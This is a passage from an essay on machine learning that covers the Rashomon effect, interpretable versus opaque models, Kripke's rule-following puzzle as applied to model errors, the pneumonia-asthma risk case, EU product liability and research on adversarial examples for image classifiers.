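David Weinberger, a philosopher whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests that some predictable relations may not reduce to any general principle, in which case there is no theory to find. People used to simplify phenomena until they fitted a model, but computers can make models as big as they need to be. Weinberger writes that in some of these models, variables affect one another "in ways so particular that we cannot derive general principles from them".

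A model could predict outcomes without containing any principles that explain them. Nearest neighbours, for example, finds the past patients most similar to a new one and bases its prediction on what happened to them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a comparison of 16 interpretable methods because the procedure is easy to follow. Yet the only general principle it offers is that similar cases tend to turn out alike. If outcomes in some part of medicine followed only local resemblances, a neural network might predict them well, and there might be little more to understand.

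Weinberger also allows that the underlying rules may be simple, and that the difficulty comes from everything affecting everything else. But in that case people do have a theory, because they know the rules and can explain why prediction is hard, as meteorologists can with the weather. Where people know no rules, the lack of a theory so far is weak evidence that none exists, since nobody in 1950 could explain how aspirin worked and an explanation was found later.

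A further assumption is that a complex model reflects a complex world. The statistician Leo Breiman had given a reason to doubt this years earlier.

### Many models for the same data

Breiman (2001) describes a researcher who has 30 variables and wants to predict an outcome from the best five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman prints three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. A reader would draw a different conclusion from each equation about which variables matter.

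Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It also occurs in models that nobody writes by hand. Removing 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. When Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on data with only three variables, starting from different random weights each time, the runs produced 32 distinct solutions that predicted about equally well.

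So the complexity of an accurate model need not reflect the complexity of the world. A network with millions of weights may be one of many models that fit the data, some of them much simpler. But we may have no more reason to think that a simple model that matches the network describes how things work. Breiman mainly criticized statisticians who fitted a short equation, found that it passed the usual tests and took it as a description of nature.

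Breiman also expected simple models to be less accurate than complex ones. A random forest, which takes a vote among perhaps 100 decision trees, was usually more accurate than a single tree but far harder to understand. Breiman graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability, and advised people to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why.

### Rudin's case for simple models

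Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. The best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with three rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The rules and COMPAS had similar error rates.

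This comparison shows that a model with 130 factors does not necessarily predict better than one with three rules, but it is limited evidence about machine-found regularities. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believes people could understand it if its owner published it.

Rudin's other examples are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model and explain it. An interpretable model did as well as the opaque ones and won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Using interpretable models helped more than changing the algorithm would have. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that power engineers could read these models and point out problems in the data.

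Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a theoretical explanation for why a simple model may fit as well as a complex one. They consider all the models whose error is within a small margin of the best. The more of these models there are, the more likely one of them is simple. For example, if a wide band of curves fits the data about equally well, the band may have room for a straight line. On all 52 datasets they tried, allowing more complex models lowered the training error at first and then made little difference.

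*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why many good models might exist. If two patients with identical records have different outcomes, no model can predict both correctly. A very flexible model will overfit to these chance differences, which pushes analysts towards simpler models. A larger share of those simpler models perform about equally well.

Breiman's results partly fit this account. A forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. The breast cancer result fits less well, because the error there fell by about half, from 5.9% to 2.9%.

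### Where simple models fall behind

By 2025 Rudin had limited the claim to noisy outcomes and data in tables, and acknowledged that very complex networks dominate in vision and language. Unfamiliar concepts are also most likely in those fields. The columns of a table, such as age or number of arrests, are concepts people have already worked out, whereas a photograph is a grid of pixels.

Breiman defines noise as the effect of variables that nobody measured, so the amount of noise depends on what the dataset includes. Two patients with identical records might differ in their genes, and a more complex model might predict better if the dataset included those genes.

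Even for data in tables, the match has become less reliable. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. One method they test is the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus some terms for pairs, so that people can inspect every part. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) publish a later ranking of 99 entries using Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one in a head-to-head comparison. These are some of the scores for the 38 datasets that involve sorting cases into classes.

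| Method | How it predicts | Elo | Average amount by which the best method's error is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | A network pretrained on other tables | 1,929 | 4% |
| LightGBM | The sum of many decision trees | 1,416 | 19% |
| Explainable boosting machine | The sum of curves that people can inspect | 1,302 | 22% |
| Random forest | A vote among many decision trees | 1,185 | 25% |
| Linear model | A weighted sum of the variables | 1,070 | 32% |

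The explainable boosting machine beats the random forest, which Breiman graded A+, and is not far behind LightGBM. So Rudin was largely right about the opaque methods that were standard for tabular data in 2018. But that conclusion doesn't extend to pretrained networks, since LimiX-2's lead over the explainable boosting machine implies odds of about 37 to 1 in its favor. The benchmark excludes data generated from a fixed formula, so most of its outcomes are probably noisy. LimiX-2's lead therefore counts against Rudin's 2025 claim that neural networks can't improve on simpler methods for noisy problems.

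Elo ratings record how often a method wins, but the winning margin can be small. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and the pretrained network TabICL 0.8440, a difference too small to matter by the standard the researchers had set in advance. The network took more than 19 minutes to score the test cases, while the boosting machine took a tenth of a second. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares methods on 40 datasets but includes no pretrained networks. The explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUC, 0.919 against 0.917 for LightGBM, and the paper's own, more compact models did slightly worse than both.

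Even when an opaque model predicts better than an interpretable one, the relation may be simple. A network pretrained on many other tables may, because of that training, estimate an ordinary curve better from a few hundred cases. An interpretable model can also leave the relation unexplained. A curve of risk against age shows the risk the model predicts at every age, but not why the risk changes.

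### What would show that a regularity is beyond people

A regularity can exceed human comprehension only if it is real. If a complicated model beats every simple one at hospital A but loses its lead at hospital B, the extra complexity may consist of shortcuts specific to hospital A. The evidence for a real regularity would be stronger if several complicated models of different designs kept their lead in new places and made similar predictions for individual patients.

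The search for a simple rule must also be good enough to find one if it exists. Older methods build a decision tree one step at a time, and Rudin points out that when such a tree does badly, nobody can tell whether the method failed or no good small tree exists. CORELS avoids this problem. It looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules,

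where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point. The program proves that no other list built from the same conditions does better on this measure, and it took less than a minute on the Florida data. If its best list is still much less accurate than a network, no short list of that kind will match the network on those data. Rudin reports that researchers can now also find all the good small trees for a dataset.

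Such a proof covers only one family of models. Engineers can look beyond that family by training simple models to copy a network's predictions on a very large number of new cases. If a copy is about as accurate as the network, the relation was simple and the network was just better at learning it from limited data. If every kind of copy loses accuracy, the relation itself is more likely to be complex.

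People would also need a fair chance to learn the regularity. Radiologists could spend months with a network and the best available tools, then try to predict which new patients the network's sign of disease would be misleading for. If they failed, that would be evidence about those radiologists and tools, and a later group might succeed.

No test of this kind can be final. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every set of data, and a relation that takes pages to state in one vocabulary may take a line in another. A table from 1880 of what sailors ate and who got scurvy would have shown that lemons worked, limes worked less well, boiled juice often failed, citric acid was useless and fresh meat helped. Any rule in those terms would have been a list of exceptions, and a careful search might have proved that no short one fitted, even though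 a single line would have been enough if the table had included a column for vitamin C.

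## What it means for a learned algorithm to make an error

People have to decide which of a model's outputs to treat as mistakes, even when nobody can state the regularity it has found. An output is a mistake only relative to some standard, and at least five standards could apply to a learned algorithm. These standards often give the same result, which may be why people rarely specify which one they mean.

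### Five standards for one scan

Suppose a woman arrives at hospital A short of breath, and the X-ray program reports pneumonia. A radiologist reads the same scan and also writes "pneumonia", which becomes the label. In fact she has heart failure, which has filled part of her lungs with fluid and can look much like pneumonia on an X-ray. Of every 100 patients whose scans look like hers, 80 have pneumonia.

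The engineers' specification requires the program to report pneumonia only when the chance is at least 90%, to spare people needless antibiotics. The program overestimates one woman's chance at 93%, so it reports pneumonia. The hospital uses these reports to decide whom a doctor sees first, so a doctor sees her within minutes and treats her heart.

| Standard | What people compare the output with | Verdict on this output |
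|---|---|---|
| Label | The answer recorded in the data | Right, because the radiologist wrote "pneumonia" |
| Fact | The patient's actual condition | Wrong, because she has heart failure |
| Best possible prediction | The likeliest answer, given only the inputs | Right, because 80 in 100 such patients have pneumonia |
| Specification | What the designers set out to build | Wrong, because her chance was below 90% |
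| Purpose | What the users need the output for | Right, because an urgent patient got prompt attention |

Changing one detail can reverse one verdict without affecting the others. If the radiologist had recognised the heart failure, the output would have been wrong when judged against the label. If the hospital had used the reports to choose drugs, the output would have been wrong for that purpose.

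The best possible prediction is the least familiar of these standards. If nothing in the scans separates the 80 patients with pneumonia from the other 20, even the best program that sees only the scans will be wrong 20 times. But this limit is hard to know. If the scans contain a faint sign that no radiologist has noticed, a program could be right more than 80% of the time, and people who thought 80% was the limit could not explain its success.

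### A calculator that answers 5

Whether a machine has departed from its specification, and so is at fault, depends heavily on what people intended. The philosopher Saul Kripke showed this with a puzzle he published in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains the puzzle in detail.

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, because there are infinitely many numbers.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that in the past you used "plus" to mean a different function, quaddition, or "quus" for short:

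*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits quaddition as well as it fits addition. So the sceptic says you should answer 5 if you want to go on using "plus" as you always have.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but the challenge is to find the fact about you that makes it false. The sceptic lets you assume a perfect memory and complete knowledge of your own mind and behaviour, so ignorance is not the problem. You never gave yourself an instruction about 68 + 57 in particular. As Kripke writes in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples". You might reply that you learned a general method, such as counting two heaps of stones together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way, so that it means something different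 for large heaps.

Kripke considers several other candidates, including mental images and the greater simplicity of addition, and argues that they all fail. If no such fact exists, it seems to follow that nobody means anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke calls "insane and intolerable". The encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* add that Kripke was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, without endorsing it.

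Knowing how a machine works does not settle which of its outputs are errors. Suppose a calculator has only ever received numbers below 57, and it displays 5 when someone enters 68 + 57. One person thinks it is an adding machine that has broken down. Another thinks it is a quadding machine working correctly, where quadding means adding if both numbers are below 57 and giving 5 otherwise. Its record fits both views. An engineer could work out from the circuits why it displayed 5, and what it would display for any other entry, and still not know which of those answers were faults. As Feser (2012) explains in *kripke contra computationalism*, Kripke's point is that what counts as a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, which is what the two people disagree about.

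In practice nobody would hesitate, because the manufacturer meant to sell a machine that adds. That intention covers 68 + 57 even if nobody at the factory ever tried that sum, and it makes the answer 5 a malfunction. (Some philosophers think Kripke's argument about machines fails. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual definition of computation, applied to physical machines, can meet the objection without becoming circular. Even so, knowing which function a machine computes would not tell us whether it was the function somebody wanted.)

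### When nobody chose the function

The designers of a learned model choose its architecture, training examples and loss function, but they do not choose the function that connects its inputs to its outputs. If they could specify the right answer for every possible input, they would not need machine learning. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) notes that people do not know the function a neural network is meant to approximate.

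The designers of the X-ray program intended it to detect pneumonia, so people can judge its answers by whether the patient has pneumonia. But that purpose does not determine how the program should get from pixels to an answer. When the program gives a surprising output, there is therefore no intended rule to check it against.

In one sense, a trained network hardly ever malfunctions, because its output is exactly what its weights determine as long as the chip does the arithmetic correctly. A network that reports pneumonia because of a metal marker on an X-ray has computed its formula as correctly as one that responds to a hazy patch, and so has a network fooled by an adversarial example. People can call such an output an error only by appealing to a standard outside the weights.

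The alternatives are also more realistic than quaddition, which nobody would build. At hospital A, the marker predicted the labels exactly as well as the haze did. For the network that learned to sort stars from moons by their location, location fitted the training pictures as well as shape would have. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) takes Kripke's argument to imply that any function that fits the observed examples can validly extend them.

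Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested language models on addition. The models were nearly perfect on numbers of the same length as those in their training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers tried six methods from the literature for improving generalisation. Many helped, some considerably, but none removed the collapse.

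In another test, they gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to show every step. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 sums right. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable, so these scores don't indicate how well they would do. But the test shows that a system can give the answers a rule requires without following the rule. *Pragmatist Intelligence* compares this to a person's silence in a cemetery, which may come from reverence or from a sore throat.

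Barman and colleagues take the sudden collapse as a sign that the models had not learned addition, since a system that had learned the rule should get worse only gradually as the numbers grow. Users can learn from the collapse where not to trust a model, but it does not answer Kripke's sceptic, because a gradual decline would also fit countless functions other than addition. People can tell that a model's answers to long sums are wrong only because they already know the rule for addition, and nobody has a comparable rule for reading chest scans.

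### Looking for a standard inside the system

Philosophers have tried to answer Kripke by finding a fact about a person or machine that determines which function it should compute. If one of these answers worked for learned models, people could identify a model's errors without an outside standard.

The most widely discussed answer appeals to dispositions, which are facts about what someone would do. On this view, you mean addition because you would give the sum if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three problems. First, some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, so you have no disposition to add them, and you might mean a function that differs from addition only for those numbers. Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions determine meaning, that answer is correct. Third, dispositions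 concern what people will say, whereas meaning seems to concern what they should say.

Simon Blackburn answered the first problem by pointing out that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before getting there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could break there without any change in its nature, but a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add some numbers.

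The first problem doesn't arise for an image model. A scan has a fixed number of pixels, each with a limited number of shades, so the number of possible scans is finite and the weights determine an output for every one. But the second problem rules out defining the right output as whatever the model would produce, because the model could then never be wrong.

Jared Warren tries to allow for error by counting only the answers that people reliably give in normal conditions, when they are not drunk or exhausted. Networks don't get drunk or tired, so engineers would have to define normal conditions differently. They could call a scan normal if it resembles the training scans, but they would have to decide which resemblances matter. They also couldn't use this definition to tell whether the network is wrong about unfamiliar scans, where people most need to know.

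Another answer, associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, is based on a system's history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function, and a heart that stops pumping has failed even though nobody designed it. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* (2002), a doctoral thesis, draws on Millikan's work and other accounts to address the problem of error.

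This suits machine learning better, because training selects weights that lower the loss. We can therefore reasonably say that the model's function is to match the labels, and that it fails when it doesn't match them. But if the radiologists who supplied the labels regularly mistook heart failure for pneumonia, a model that repeats their mistake is doing what training selected it to do.

Selection also cannot separate properties that always occurred together. If the haze and the marker had both appeared in every diseased training scan and in no healthy one, responding to either would have lowered the loss by the same amount. The training history would then not determine the right answer for a scan with only the marker. Critics of the biological version make a similar point about frogs, which snap at any small, dark, moving thing. In the ponds where frogs evolved, such things were usually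 flies, so it is unclear whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

David Lewis defended the simpler answer that adding large numbers means going on in the same way as before, while quadding them does not. He thought some properties were more natural than others, and that quaddition was less natural than addition because its definition needs an extra clause. That may rule out quaddition, but sorting pictures by location is no less natural than sorting them by shape. The answer is also risky when a model may have found an unknown principle, because a valid principle might look unnatural to people who lack the concepts for it.

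Kripke's answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, is that a community sets the standard. People accept that someone is adding if that person's answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct answers that don't. Barman and colleagues point out that this correction never ends for a human speaker, whereas a model is tested only against a fixed record of past judgements. If agreement among radiologists were the whole standard, a program could never be right when it disagreed with them. Medical practice partly avoids this problem because doctors also rely on biopsies and on what later happens to the patient.

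### Asthma and the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method based on a weighted sum of the inputs. Another method produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

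Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. But *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's account for the AAAS, reports that when researchers asked doctors about the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death, they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana's slides *Transparent ML* (2017) add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. This explanation is the doctors' judgement, not an experimental result. Testing it directly would require withholding intensive care from some patients with asthma, which would be unethical.

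Suppose, using invented figures, that 6% of patients with asthma died after intensive care and 20% would have died at home. A model that predicts a 6% risk is accurate for the patients in the records. If a hospital sends 100 such patients home because of this prediction, 20 of them die instead of six.

The rule was right according to the labels, which recorded who had died. It was probably also close to the best possible prediction, since the inputs included a patient's medical history and test results but not the care the patient would later receive. Patients with asthma who received the usual care did die less often, so the rule described them correctly, but it was wrong if taken to mean that asthma protected them. Without that care, they would have been at much higher risk. Caruana and colleagues describe the rule as a true pattern in the data, but also write that models "incorrectly learn"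 that asthma lowers risk.

The specification was ambiguous in the same way. A model that predicts deaths in hospital records satisfies the instruction "predict the probability of death", but the researchers wanted a risk estimate that doctors could use before deciding whether to admit someone, and the rule was dangerously wrong for that purpose.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew ways to correct this, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing a single weight.

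Caruana and colleagues later trained a model of the same family as the explainable boosting machine on 9,847 patients from the earlier project and tested it on another 4,352. It learned the same asthma pattern. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death, perhaps for similar reasons, and the earlier study had missed both of these patterns. The model's AUC of 0.858 was the highest of the five methods compared, so its test score did not reveal the problem.

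Other parts of the model were harder to judge. The predicted risk rose suddenly at age 67 and again at 86. The researchers suggested that the first jump might reflect changes in insurance and activity after retirement. They thought the second might reflect differences in how doctors treat patients over 85, or might be an artefact of the model. They proposed training on a different sample to see whether it persisted.

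The model's treatment of heart rate is a practical version of Kripke's puzzle. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero. The model would still return a risk for a patient with a recorded rate of 80. Neither the labels nor the designers' intentions determine what that risk should be, so people could find out whether it was wrong only by following such patients.

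### Who is right when the algorithm and the expert disagree

Suppose an algorithm and an expert answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 scans, and their answers are judged against each patient's actual condition. The algorithm is right 95% of the time and the expert 90%. Assume that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

The expert is wrong about 100 scans, and the algorithm is right about 95 of those. The algorithm is wrong about 50 scans, and the expert is right about 45 of those. On a yes-or-no question, the two disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so they disagree about 140 scans. The algorithm is right in 95 of these disagreements, or 68%. In general, if *a* is the algorithm's accuracy and *e* is the expert's, the algorithm's share is

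*a*(1 − *e*) / [*a*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *a*)].

If the algorithm's accuracy falls to 70% on unfamiliar scans and the expert's stays at 90%, they disagree about 340 scans in 1,000. The algorithm is right in only 70 of those, or 21%. But the expert may also do worse on unfamiliar scans. If the expert's accuracy fell to 60%, the algorithm would be right in 61% of disagreements. Whichever is more accurate on a given kind of scan will be right in more than half of the disagreements about it.

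To settle a single disagreement, a hospital therefore has to know which kind of scan it has. Tests can show that the algorithm is right 95% of the time on scans like those tested. But a scan that looks ordinary to a radiologist may differ from those scans in a way that affects the algorithm's accuracy. Without a theory of why the algorithm's predictions hold, nobody knows whether the 68% or the 21% figure applies.

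A disagreement is weak evidence that a scan is unfamiliar. If one scan in ten is unfamiliar, 1,000 scans will produce about 126 disagreements over familiar scans and 34 over unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar scans account for about a fifth of the disagreements, twice their share of all scans. The algorithm is right in about 58% of disagreements overall.

The errors of algorithms and experts are often correlated. A blurred scan may mislead both, and an algorithm that learns from experts' labels can learn their mistakes. The numbers of shared errors in the correlated rows below are invented.

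| Per 1,000 scans | Both wrong | Only the algorithm right | Only the expert right | Algorithm's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, independent errors | 5 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Familiar, correlated errors | 30 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Unfamiliar, independent errors | 30 | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| Unfamiliar, correlated errors | 60 | 40 | 240 | 14% |

Each additional shared error removes one case from each of the two middle columns. The difference between those columns stays the same while their total shrinks, so the result moves further in favour of the expert or the algorithm, whichever is more accurate. On familiar scans, if the expert made every mistake that the algorithm made, the algorithm would be right in every disagreement. Correlated errors therefore push the 68% and 21% figures further apart, which makes the choice between them matter more. They also increase the number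 of errors that cannot be found by looking for disagreements.

The 68% also combines two kinds of disagreement, and when a disease is rare, the algorithm can be right far more often in one kind than in the other. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are sick, and the algorithm and the expert keep their accuracies of 95% and 90% for sick and healthy patients alike, with independent errors within each group. The algorithm flags about 455 patients whom the expert considers healthy, and only about 10 of them are sick. The algorithm is still right in 68% of all disagreements, because in most of them the expert suspects disease and the algorithm correctly does not. So when the algorithm flags a patient whom the expert considers healthy, its higher overall accuracy can be a poor guide to which of them is right.

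### When the law calls a product defective

When a product injures someone, a court has to decide whether it was defective, even if nobody understands how it works. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets common rules for such cases. It counts software as a product, and courts can hold manufacturers liable for a defective product without finding them at fault. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, so neither the old law nor the new one covered products from that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by moving the date one day earlier.

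Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The preamble to *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explains that the test concerns safety rather than fitness for use, and that the relevant expectations are those of the public at large. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release. If a product's sole purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, they must also consider whether it failed to do so.

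Of the five standards, purpose is the closest to this test, although the public's expectations determine how much safety is enough. If a company sold a program for deciding which patients to admit, and the program sent patients with asthma home, its accuracy on past records would probably be a weak defence. A product is not defective just because a better one exists, so a program need not make the best possible predictions. A single wrong diagnosis might not make a program defective either, since people can hardly expect it to be right every time, but the directive sets no acceptable error rate.

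The directive largely avoids Kripke's puzzle. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for behaviour that causes harm, so the injured person does not have to show that the program departed from a function its designers chose.

A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, and a surprising diagnosis is seldom so clearly a malfunction.

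Courts must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it despite the manufacturer's disclosures. That difficulty may come in particular from technical or scientific complexity, and the preamble mentions machine learning as a possible source of such complexity. Claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works, but its opacity alone does not create the presumption. They still have to show that the defect or link is likely, perhaps with evidence that the program often failed on similar patients. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

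Manufacturers also escape liability if they prove that the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was released, or while they still controlled it, was not enough to discover the defect. A model's opacity would not automatically establish this defence. In the pneumonia project, a simpler model trained on the same data exposed the asthma pattern, so a court might decide that the manufacturer of a neural network could have found such a defect without understanding the network. Member states may keep existing rules that deny manufacturers this defence, and may introduce new ones for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies them. Where the defence succeeds, the manufacturer pays nothing under the directive, and the loss may fall on the injured person.

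## Adversarial examples: mistakes, features people cannot see, or artefacts

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often in ways people cannot see, so that a model changes its answer. The cat photograph that Google's image recogniser labelled guacamole is one. The label is factually wrong because the photograph still shows a cat.

Most researchers first treated such answers as mistakes, but the network might be responding to a pattern that people can't see and that usually goes with the label. If so, it would rely on the same pattern when it labels ordinary photographs correctly, and nobody would know why many of its answers are correct.

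### A weakness that networks share

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described a quick way to make them. Whereas training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, this method keeps the weights fixed and shifts every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. A shift no larger than the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store made a network label a panda as a gibbon. Larger shifts left handwritten digits legible, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

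Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even very accurate networks had not learned the concepts behind their labels. They compared such a network to a Potemkin village, a row of fake house fronts that look real from the road. One suspected cause was overfitting to chance patterns in the training images.

But an image altered to fool one network often fools others that have different designs and training images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, measured this with attacks meant to draw a particular wrong label from one network. A newly trained network gave the same wrong label 52.1% of the time. Accidents memorised from one training set can't easily be the whole explanation, because networks trained on different images would memorise different accidents and so have different weaknesses. The result doesn't prove that the networks have detected anything real, though,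 because networks trained in similar ways could share a flaw.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause. In a model that adds up weighted pixel values, many small shifts can have a large total effect. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers, each with a weight of about 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker raises every number with a positive weight by 0.007 and lowers the rest by the same amount, the total rises by about 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007, or 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically change the total by about 0.03, so ordinary noise does much less harm.

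Many neural networks behave like a simple sum within small regions of possible images, though not overall. The explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the path between them crosses many regions, more than a path in a random direction does. So the assumption is false as stated, although small shifts could still add up if neighbouring regions behave alike. The arithmetic also does not show whether the small weights that an attacker exploits are useless or help the network get ordinary images right.

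### Features that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues argue that many of them help. Their measure of usefulness, the average of label times feature or *y* × *f*(*x*), describes how a feature does on ordinary inputs. To find out how well it survives an attack, they let an attacker change each input in whatever allowed way hurts most, and then take the average again:

robust usefulness = average of the lowest possible *y* × *f*(*x* + *δ*),

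where *δ* is any change within a set size. A feature is robust if this average stays above zero. It is non-robust if it is useful on ordinary inputs but the attacker can push the average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong label. People choose which changes count as small, usually because they can't see them, so whether a feature is robust depends partly on human eyesight.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task to show how a non-robust feature can be the best one available. Every item belongs to class +1 or class −1. One clear feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also, say, 10,000 faint features, each a random number with a mean of 0.03 in class +1 and −0.03 in class −1, and a standard deviation of 1.

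A single faint feature has the right sign 51.2% of the time. Averaging 10,000 independent features of this kind keeps the shift of 0.03 but divides the random variation by 100, the square root of 10,000. The shift is then three times the standard deviation of the average, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 can lower a clear feature from 1 to 0.94, which is still plainly positive. The same change is tiny compared with the ordinary variation of any one faint feature, but it moves the average of the faint features from 0.03 to −0.03.

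| Feature | Right on ordinary items | Usefulness | Right under attack | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clear feature | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.84 |
| One faint feature | 51.2% | 0.03 | 48.8% | −0.03 |
| The average of all the faint features | 99.87% | 0.95 | 0.13% | −0.95 |

A model that uses the average does badly when judged against the true classes, because it gets nearly every altered item wrong, but it does much better when judged against the best possible prediction. Someone who knew exactly how the two classes differ, but not that the item had been altered, should bet on the wrong class at odds of about 3.5 million to 1, because the clear feature favours the true class by 19 to 1 while the faint ones together favour the wrong class by about 66 million to 1.

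Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on this task, high accuracy on ordinary items limits accuracy on attacked ones. A model that is right on 99% of ordinary items can be right on at most 19% of attacked items, and at 96% the limit is 76%. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself. Attacks also transfer between models here, since any model trained for accuracy will use the faint features, and the same shifts will reverse them.

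The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the computer finds the worst allowed change to each training example and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered version. In the artificial task, this produces a model that uses only the clear feature and is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, but reduced it when they used the whole dataset. That fits the idea that the networks had to give up useful but fragile information, but it doesn't show that the information was there.

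### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues looked for that information in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They first trained a network normally. Then they chose a target class for each training image, altered the image very slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. A picture anyone would recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on the altered images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

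In one version they chose each target at random. In another they used a fixed rule so that, for example, every dog became a cat and every cat became something else. They repeated both versions with larger photographs from a restricted set of ImageNet classes.

| Training images | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Correct on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with their correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
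| Altered, with random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

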